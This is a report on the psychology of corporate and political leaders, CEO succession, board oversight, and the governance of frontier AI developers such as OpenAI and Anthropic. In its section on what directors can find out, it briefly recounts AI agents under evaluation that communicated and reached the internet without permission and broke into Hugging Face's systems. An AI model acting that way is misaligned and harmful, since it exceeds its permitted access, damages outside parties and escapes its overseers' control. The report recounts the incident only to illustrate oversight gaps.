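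These measures are crude. A large pay gap may mean that the board thinks the chief executive is exceptionally valuable, and a public relations team may choose the photograph. A 2015 study by Angela Carey and colleagues, with more than 4,800 participants, found almost no connection between narcissism and how often people say "I". Still, the result on extremes matches what Quigley and colleagues found for outsiders, and it may explain why studies of averages find so little.

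Studies of U.S. presidents have found a similar kind of harm. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) and Ashley Watts and colleagues (2013) both used personality ratings of 42 presidents that Rubenzer and Faschingbauer had collected from biographers. In the 2012 study, historians gave better ratings to presidents with more "fearless dominance", a mix of boldness and social confidence, especially for persuading the public and handling crises. Impulsive and antisocial traits had little connection with overall ratings, but they were associated with impeachment resolutions in Congress and with tolerance of unethical behavior by subordinates.

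Watts and colleagues found that "grandiose" narcissism, the outgoing and domineering kind, was associated with higher overall ratings, greater persuasiveness and more new legislation among presidents. It was also associated with impeachment resolutions, bending the rules and putting political success ahead of good policy. Presidents scored higher on it than the general public, and recent presidents scored higher than earlier ones. Hindsight can't easily explain why the same trait was associated with both greatness and rule-breaking, though it may have led the biographers who rated them to credit successful presidents with boldness. Anyone choosing a leader on results alone could favor the trait without noticing its drawbacks.

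### The case for overconfident leaders

David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh asked in 2012 why companies keep hiring overconfident chief executives if they make poor acquisitions. They used both the stock option measure and the press measure, with data from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research, obtained more patents and had patents that later inventors cited more often. These companies also got more patents and citations for each dollar of research spending, so higher spending alone doesn't explain their results. Their share prices were more volatile.

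The gains in innovation appeared only in innovative industries, as one would expect if confidence helps when there are good risky projects to pursue and only wastes money when there aren't. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe found a similar link between overconfidence and patents in earlier data, from 1980 to 1994, and it was stronger in more competitive industries. They reasoned that chief executives worry that a failed project would hurt their reputation, and that those who underestimate the chance of failure worry less.

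Confidence may also make success more likely. A presentation by Banerjee, Dai and colleagues lists benefits of this kind, including that optimists work harder to meet their own forecasts. A project needs investors, recruits and partners who believe in it, and an honest forecast of its chances might put them off. Without people who overrated their chances, some useful technologies might have arrived much later. Even a failed attempt can help competitors, who learn from it without paying for it.

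AI development is as innovative and competitive as any industry, so of all the corporate research, these findings are probably the most relevant to frontier AI developers. They imply that a board interested only in technical success has reason to choose an overconfident leader. But patents and share prices don't measure harm to people outside the company. A leader who is more willing to try a project with long odds may also be more willing to release a product whose dangers are unclear, a possibility Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh did not study.

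### Hubris syndrome

Some observers think leaders are often normal until power changes them. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a neurologist, began lecturing on illness in heads of government in 2002. He borrowed the phrase "intoxication of power" from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to his *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a description of "hubris syndrome" based on American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous 100 years. Their examples included the prime ministers David Lloyd George and Margaret Thatcher.

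Owen told the occupational psychologist Ian Bushnell that the syndrome is an acquired change, triggered by power in people who had seemed normal, and that it usually fades once they lose power. The table paraphrases the 14 signs published with Bushnell's *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2014). Nine overlap with the official criteria for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder, and Owen and Davidson considered the other five unique to the syndrome.

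| Sign | Overlaps with |
|---|---|
| Sees the world mainly as a place to use power and win glory | Narcissistic |
| Tends to do things because they will look good | Narcissistic |
| Cares too much about image | Narcissistic |
| Talks about current work in a messianic way | Narcissistic |
| Treats the organization's interests and his or her own as identical | Unique |
| Uses the third person or the royal "we" | Unique |
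| Trusts his or her own judgment too far and scorns advice | Narcissistic |
| Feels able to achieve almost anything | Narcissistic |
| Feels answerable to history or God, not to colleagues or the public | Narcissistic |
| Is certain that history or God will prove him or her right | Unique |
| Loses touch with reality, often while becoming isolated | Antisocial |
| Is restless, reckless and impulsive | Unique |
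| Lets moral conviction outweigh practical matters, cost and results | Unique |
| Fails through neglect of detail, out of too much self-confidence | Histrionic |

A leader has the syndrome if he or she shows at least three signs, including one of the unique ones, which is a low bar. If an ordinary leader had a 10 percent chance of seeming to show each sign, and the signs were independent, about 13 percent of ordinary leaders would qualify. If the chance were 20 percent, about 47 percent would. The actual figures would differ because real signs tend to occur together, but an observer reading several biographies of a famous person will easily find three.

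Psychiatrists have been interested but cautious. Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, called the guidance useful but the description "still at an early stage". Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, is more favorable, but the evidence he describes is thin. No diagnostic system includes the syndrome. Nobody has tested whether experts agree on who has it, since the leaders concerned are unlikely to cooperate. Selten knew of no study that had followed its course systematically. Owen believes it usually goes away, but Selten says anecdotes suggest that the lack of self-criticism often lasts.

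Selten proposed a simpler definition, in which a person becomes grandiose, and also irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or careless about planning, after gaining great power or success. He pointed out that 12 of the original 14 signs are forms of grandiosity, and that arrogance does little harm in someone who still plans ahead. He suggested testing the definition by following successful young politicians and businesspeople over time, because biographies written after the fact can't reliably show whether someone changed.

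The only laboratory evidence he cited comes from speech. Researchers compared leaders' use of "we" and "I" and found more "we" among those they considered hubristic. One such study, *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022), looked for markers of this kind in the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. A leader might also say "we" more often because they now speak for a larger government. Chatterjee and Hambrick treated "I" as the sign of a narcissist, so either pronoun could be read as a warning sign in a chief executive.

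There is better evidence that success and praise change how chief executives behave. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions and found that chief executives paid more above the market price when their companies had recently done well and the press had praised them. Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives who won awards from business magazines with others who had seemed equally likely to win. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse, while the winners were paid more and spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. Comparing similar people before and after the award makes it less likely that the winners had always been different, but it doesn't show that their personalities changed, because fame also brings more invitations to write and join boards.

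Owen and Davidson's remedies don't depend on a diagnosis. The Psychologist reported in 2009 that they saw most hope in term limits and in holding leaders to account, and that they also valued leaders who can bear being laughed at. Selten would go further and ban anyone from holding power for more than eight years. Companies have no equivalent limit, and founders often run theirs for much longer.

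### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tried to see what power does by giving it to people at random, but in many experiments the participants only think about power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues had people write about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, and then draw a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had written about having power, 33 percent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backward to others, compared with 12 percent of the rest. The researchers took this to mean that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

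A large project called Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment at about 20 universities and found essentially no difference. A 2010 study of "power posing" reported that standing or sitting expansively for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks, but it had only 42 participants. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. Dana Carney, the lead researcher on the original study, said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real. Her co-author Amy Cuddy maintained that the poses do make people feel more powerful.

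Experiments that give people real power over money are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let participants decide how to divide payments between themselves and their followers. These leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the total for everyone. Leaders with more followers did this more, as did those with more ways to divide the money. In a second experiment, people who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their behavior also worsened as they held power. Together the experiments had 718 participants. They involved small sums in a laboratory, which is very different from running a company for a decade.

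Other researchers think power mostly frees people to do what they were already inclined to do. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did. It also cites an experiment in which students who kept track of what they were owed used power selfishly, while students who liked to help others did not. *Power and Autistic Traits*, which discusses Owen's idea, suggests a compromise in which power strengthens tendencies that were already stronger than average. If that is right, a contest that favors dominant people gives power to the people whom power will change the most.

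### Leaders who fear AI and build it anyway

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders who hold this view and still build the technology usually argue that others will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if careful people are in front. These leaders see the risk, but they could still be overconfident about how careful their own companies are, and their argument depends on that judgment. If the leaders of eight developers each believed that their own company was the most careful, at least seven would be wrong.

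Self-selection makes this more likely. Suppose 20 qualified people each consider starting an AI company, and another company would in fact make the world somewhat less safe. Each person independently has an 84 percent chance of judging this correctly and staying out. The chance that at least one goes ahead is still about 97 percent, and anyone who does will be among those who most overrated the idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen without vanity or bad motives, as long as people make honest mistakes and can act without anyone else's agreement.

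The curse doesn't prove that any particular founder was wrong. If a reckless rival would have reached the same point just as soon, having a fairly careful company in the lead is an improvement, even if its founder overrates it. The main disagreement is about whether a new company speeds up the others and whether it stays careful once it has to compete with them. A founder can allow for the curse by asking how many well-informed people considered the same choice and declined.

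Goel and Thakor's point about information seems especially relevant among the findings on personality. A leader who is sure their company is the safe one has less reason to pay for outside testing or to delay a release to wait for the results. Their result comes from theory, but a board could check it against a company's budgets and release dates. The research on narcissism and psychopathic traits is less useful, because the effects are small and most of the studies are of people with much less power.

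Hubris syndrome is a poor test for these leaders. The head of a company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity has to talk about its mission in large terms, and may sincerely think that moral reasons justify the risks. Several of Owen and Davidson's signs would describe the job as much as the person, so they can't be used to tell a sincere leader from a reckless one. Assessing anyone from a distance is also difficult. It is more informative to ask whether a leader has said in advance what evidence would make the company stop, and has given someone else the power to enforce that commitment.

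## How boards choose and watch a chief executive

In an ordinary company, the directors have the power to enforce a commitment to stop, but they work part-time, roughly 250 hours a year according to surveys of American directors. The chief executive works full-time and employs the people who write the directors' briefing papers.

### The steps of a succession

A careful board starts planning for the next chief executive soon after it appoints the current one. It first makes an emergency plan, which names the person who would take over immediately if the chief executive died, fell ill or left. When McDonald's chief executive, James Cantalupo, died of a heart attack in April 2004, the board promoted his deputy, Charlie Bell, the same day. Bell soon learned that he had cancer and resigned in November, and the board promoted another long-serving insider, Jim Skinner. At an AI developer, the plan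 also has to settle who may approve or halt the release of a model in the meantime. OpenAI's rules give that decision to the chief executive or a designated alternative, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The directors then list what the company will need over the next five or ten years, ideally before anyone mentions a name. Otherwise they tend to pick people like themselves. Edward Zajac and James Westphal found in 1996 that new chief executives tended to resemble the directors in age and background when the board was more powerful than the departing chief executive, and tended to resemble the departing chief executive when the board was less powerful. An AI developer's board would have to decide when it writes the list whether it wants someone willing to delay a profitable model, because the directors will later interview candidates only for what is on it.

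Preparing inside candidates takes years. The board moves promising executives through different jobs and meets them often enough to form its own opinion. Some boards groom a single heir, and others run an open contest. Anthea Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan found in 2004 that companies did better after promoting an heir they had groomed than after promoting another insider or hiring an outsider. Contests also drive away good executives. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt in 2000, the two losing finalists left within weeks to run Home Depot and 3M.

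If the board looks outside the company, it usually hires a search firm, which draws up a list of candidates for the directors to interview. The sociologist Rakesh Khurana argued in 2002 that these boards considered surprisingly few people, mostly well-known executives at admired companies, and gave charisma too much weight. This kind of search favors narcissistic candidates, who tend to make their best impression early.

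Boards then check their preferred candidate, but they sometimes skimp on this when they are in a hurry. Most of Hewlett-Packard's directors had never met Léo Apotheker when they appointed him in 2010, and they dismissed him 11 months later. Scott Thompson left as Yahoo's chief executive in 2012, four months into the job, after an investor pointed out that his official biography listed a computer science degree he did not have. Yahoo at first called this an inadvertent error.

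The last step is the handover. Former chief executives often stay on as chairman, which keeps their knowledge available but makes it awkward for the successor to undo their decisions. Quigley and Hambrick found in 2012 that new leaders of high-technology companies changed less when their predecessor stayed on as chairman. At Disney, Bob Iger remained as executive chairman after Bob Chapek took over in 2020. Within three years the board had dismissed Chapek and brought Iger back.

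The most common failure in choosing a chief executive is starting too late. In a 2010 survey of 140 directors and chief executives by Stanford University and the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, more than half could not immediately name a successor, and 39 percent said they had no viable inside candidate. Their boards spent an average of two hours a year on succession. The survey is old, and Heidrick & Struggles sells help with succession, but boards have plausible reasons to delay. Raising succession can look like a vote of no confidence, and the chief executive usually controls which junior executives the directors get to know.

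A listed company's nominating committee often leads the search for a new chief executive, and Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on that committee. The full board could still overrule the committee, but she would help decide which candidates the other directors see.

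### Why oversight weakens with time

In 1998, the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach proposed an explanation for why boards become less independent. In their model, nobody knows at first how able a new chief executive is, so the directors judge from the company's results. If the results are bad, they may replace the chief executive. If the results are good, the chief executive looks hard to replace and can bargain for more pay and for friendlier directors in vacant board seats. The board wants to keep the chief executive, so it concedes some of both. The less independent board then monitors less closely, which makes it less likely to discover that it overestimated the chief executive.

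Even fully independent directors gain less from monitoring someone with a good record. Suppose they think that a chief executive is better than the average replacement by an amount m, and that their uncertainty about this follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If they could find out the truth and replace anyone worse than average, the expected gain would be

s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−m/s) is the chance that the chief executive is really worse than a replacement. For a newcomer with m at zero, the gain is 0.40s. Once m equals s it is 0.08s, and once m is twice s it is less than 0.01s. A good reputation of one standard deviation therefore removes about four-fifths of the reason to check.

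Accepting less scrutiny to keep a successful chief executive may be a sensible bargain for shareholders, but it rests entirely on the directors' opinion of how well that person runs the business. Good profits are weak evidence of whether someone would hold back a dangerous model, yet they reduce the scrutiny that might reveal this.

In a 2014 study of large American companies, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen called directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office "co-opted". When co-opted directors made up more of the board, the chief executive was less likely to lose the job over poor results. Pay was also higher but no more closely tied to results, and the company invested more. Many co-opted directors were formally independent but did not behave that way. The share of the board that was independent and had joined before the chief executive took office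 predicted monitoring better than the share that was independent regardless of when they joined.

Chief executives who last long enough to have many co-opted directors may be better at the job. Coles, Daniel and Naveen controlled for time in office, but their data do not include a board's private reasons for trusting someone.

A director is co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. On a ten-member board that replaces one director a year, half the directors are co-opted after five years and all of them after ten. A founder who has always been chief executive starts with a fully co-opted board. Apart from Sam Altman himself, Adam D'Angelo was the only OpenAI director in October 2025 who had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019.

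The measure is crude for AI developers because it records when directors arrived but not who chose them. A separate trust, not Dario Amodei, picks most of Anthropic's directors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

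### How often boards dismiss a chief executive, and why

Companies rarely announce that they have fired their chief executive, so researchers have to infer it. They commonly count a departure as forced turnover if the press reported that the board pushed the person out. They also count it if a chief executive under 60 left for reasons other than death, illness or another job, or retired with less than six months' notice. By this kind of measure, large American companies dismiss about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. At that rate, a chief executive would have about an 18 percent chance of being dismissed within ten years.

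In 2010, the finance scholar Lucian Taylor examined whether a 2 percent dismissal rate is too low. In his model, directors update their opinion of the chief executive as profits come in, and fire the person when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. To match the real dismissal rate, the directors had to behave as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concluded that most of this amount reflected entrenchment, meaning that directors find dismissal unpleasant or feel loyal to the person, rather than a real cost to shareholders. The model predicts that shareholder value would rise by about 3 percent without that reluctance.

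The estimate depends on how quickly the directors in Taylor's model learn from profits. If a board needs as long to judge a chief executive as Berry and Fowler needed to judge a football coach, patience is more reasonable than it looks. Boards may also dismiss chief executives more often than the 2 percent figure suggests, because many apparent retirements are probably quiet dismissals. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen estimated in 2021 that 38 to 55 percent of all departures would not have happened if results had been good.

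Boards also hold chief executives responsible for slumps that hit the whole industry. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that chief executives were about twice as likely to lose their jobs when their industry was doing very badly (at the 10th percentile) as when it was doing very well (at the 90th). Directors may be mistaking a slump for poor leadership, when they should be comparing their company with its competitors. They could also be acting rationally, if a slump tests skills that a boom does not.

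A boom protects chief executives from dismissal. AI developers have grown very fast, so their directors have seen little of the bad financial news that normally leads boards to act. A serious safety lapse might not reduce revenue for years, if ever, so a board that waits for poor financial results would learn of it too late.

### Board oversight at AI developers

Most of the large AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver had any meaningful board oversight of these risks. At most of the others, the decision to release a model was largely up to the chief executive.

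The table gives some of the scores for the five leading developers among the 12, as a percentage of what each criterion asks for.

| Developer | Risk governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive in charge of risk | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
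| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

These scores measure written commitments. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have board committees that oversee risk in general, but a company gets no credit for a committee its framework doesn't mention. A company could also score well and ignore its own policy, but outsiders can hold it only to what it has written down.

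Anthropic scored 25 percent for board oversight because its directors received reports on risk but had no committee for the subject. It has since set up a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, the former Microsoft finance chief, KSL reported in October 2026. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows about testing a product before selling it. But he also runs a very large company. Neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they will depend heavily on staff for technical judgments.

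The committee helps oversee safety but doesn't decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must both approve only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final word on a release.

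OpenAI's directors have more explicit powers. A Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses each model and advises the chief executive, who decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then order changes or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, which keeps him at some distance from the business, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

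A power to halt a release is weaker than a requirement to approve it. If OpenAI's committee does nothing, the model is released, so its members have to notice a problem, agree on it and act before the launch date. Stelling and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the advisory group taking part. If approval were required, management would have to persuade the committee, though a busy committee might approve whatever it received.

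*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for arrangements like these. A company should say publicly who inside it can stop a model's training or release, and who answers for allowing it. It should give an identifiable person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. A company that has never stopped a training run or release should say so.

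Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the number of stops is hard to interpret, since frequent stops might mean a vigilant committee or careless work earlier on. They think it is more useful to count the decisions that changed after someone objected, provided the objection came before the decision and from a person whose pay did not depend on the outcome. Naming one responsible person may also lead that person to avoid reasonable risks for fear of blame, so they propose judging the decision by what the person knew at the time. The proposal draws on practice in banking, medicine and other fields, but nobody has tested it at an AI developer.

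A board also has to be able to afford to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that before approving one, directors should ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and executives' pay. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. One 90-day delay would probably not threaten its survival, but repeated delays would be harder to bear because its computing bills would come due whether or not it had a new product to sell.

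### What directors can find out

All these powers depend on information, and directors get most of theirs from the person they supervise. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also gives directors more reasons to interfere, so strict directors may be told less. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira concluded in 2007 that a friendlier board can sometimes serve shareholders better because it hears more. Strict directors of an AI developer therefore need sources of their own. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he had not been consistently candid with them.

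Information from inside a company also helps a board make better decisions about its leader. Francesca Cornelli, Zbigniew Kominek and Alexander Ljungqvist studied boards of companies owned by private equity investors, who have a lot of money at stake and follow their companies closely. These boards relied much more on "soft" information, such as their impressions of the chief executive's competence, than on financial figures. The soft information helped them avoid firing chief executives for bad luck.

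Sometimes management does not understand a problem either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents under evaluation were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The company did not grasp the significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Management could not have explained the problem to directors before then, but a director who spoke regularly to the engineers might at least have heard that the agents were behaving oddly.

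Employees are among the best sources of bad news. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees brought 17 percent of them to light, auditors 10 percent and the securities regulator 7 percent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

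Companies differ widely in what they promise staff who raise concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90 percent on this point. Its staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director instead. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no promise against retaliation, although the company had published a separate policy on raising concerns. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

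### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a program manager. OpenAI initially said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

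Each of them disputes this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni said he believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

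Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press about models that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and had kept his managers informed. They said the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for dealing with outside evaluators and to honor its promise to let them work inside the company.

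OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons or link them to METR.

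US Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand an explanation. The law is less favorable to the researchers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that California generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their own company, but not those who give information to private outsiders. He thought it probably shouldn't protect them, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals until more facts came out (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

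The two sides have not published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its technical secrets, and an employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel case private. The researchers have reputations to defend. Their warning about fear among the staff is easier to assess, because it could be correct even if every dismissal was justified. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer. The directors would have trouble noticing, since they would hear of fewer problems.

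A board committee could settle more of a dispute over the dismissal of safety staff than a public argument can, because its members can read the evidence without publishing it. OpenAI could require its Safety and Security Committee to review any such dismissal before it takes effect, and to tell employees whether the evidence supported the reasons given. The review would slow management somewhat in urgent cases, but management could suspend someone's access to confidential material while the committee decided.

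## Who has the legal power to remove each leader

Directors are more likely to confront a chief executive who can't replace them. An American board can dismiss its chief executive by majority vote without needing a reason. Shareholders have a say only through the directors they elect. In Delaware, whose law governs most of the largest American companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time, and so can replace directors until the board does what he or she wants.

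A leader's legal security therefore depends on how many directors must vote to dismiss them and who chooses those directors. At most of the leading AI developers, voting power is not proportional to stock ownership, as it is in an ordinary company.

### Anthropic's shares and seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no share of the profits.

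| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
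| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a mission guardian, a body that can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon. The Trust was to gain the power to elect most of the board over time. It has had the right to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

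Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth position was vacant in November 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

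Anthropic's trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can remove the chief executive only through the directors they choose. They must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee under the controlled-company exemption, so she learns of new trustees in advance but can't veto them.

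The general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' Class F share decides that vote. Besides the Amodeis, the founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Lichtenberg reported that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives the even split among seven people as one reason the founders needed special votes to keep control.

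Dario Amodei can't vote the Class F share alone. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders' control can therefore become more concentrated before it ends, because the majority needed falls from four founders in a group of seven to two in a group of three. Any two of the remaining three, possibly the Amodei siblings, could then cast 50.1 percent of the vote.

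Once the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now control. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove directors from such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Trust's share has no expiration date. A chief executive who takes over after the founders leave would therefore face little risk of removal by shareholders and a greater risk from the Trust.

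### The votes needed to dismiss Dario Amodei

Under Delaware's default rules, a board decision requires at least four of Anthropic's seven directors to be present and a majority of those present to vote for it. If every seat is filled, the Trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei over the objections of the other three.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), only three directors chosen by the Trust were in office on October 7, 2026. They were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The software executive Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor elected by the preferred shareholders. The table shows how the empty seat changes the count.

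| Situation | Votes needed | Could the Trust's directors do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled, everyone attends | 4 of 7 | Yes, if all four agree |
| One Trust seat vacant, all six attend | 4 of 6 | No, they need one more vote |
| One Trust seat vacant, Amodei stays out of the meeting | 3 of 5 | Yes, if all three agree |
| One Trust seat vacant, only the Trust's three attend | None would count | No, too few are present |

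If Amodei attends but abstains, he in effect votes against his own dismissal, because dismissal requires a majority of the directors present. The other three directors could also prevent a vote by staying away. With one seat empty, Razavi's vote would therefore probably decide the matter.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its charter also let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have one in a vote on his own job, so a 3–3 vote to remove him would fail. But he could break ties on some decisions that usually come before a dismissal, such as whether to hire outside lawyers to investigate a complaint, because he may have no conflict if the complaint is about someone else. With one of the Trust's seats empty, he could therefore outvote the Trust's directors on such a decision if his sister and Razavi agreed with him.

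The Trust can solve this by filling the seat, but Zinner noted that one of its four seats requires additional approval. If that approval were slow or never came, the Trust would again have only three directors. The Trust can also replace directors who won't act. If the trustees decide on directors by majority vote, as they do on new trustees, three of the four current trustees would have to agree.

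If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he would still be a director. He holds one of the board seats filled by the general vote, and he would keep it unless that vote removed him.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Published accounts disagree about who can take away the Trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. Some accounts put the threshold at 85 percent, a figure that seems to come from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of an older charter.

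All of these accounts describe Anthropic before it went public. loops reviewed the company's charter, as amended in September 2026, and found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops presumed that any power to end the Trust without its consent was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

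Mowshowitz has the best answer for the company that went public in November. The commentator concluded from its October registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The share classes fit this reading. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside investors can't assemble a large majority without them. Class E gives employees no money and no say in ordinary elections, so it makes sense mainly as a way to get their consent to a few exceptional decisions. Investors who hold Class N shares have no part in this. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, both in Class N.

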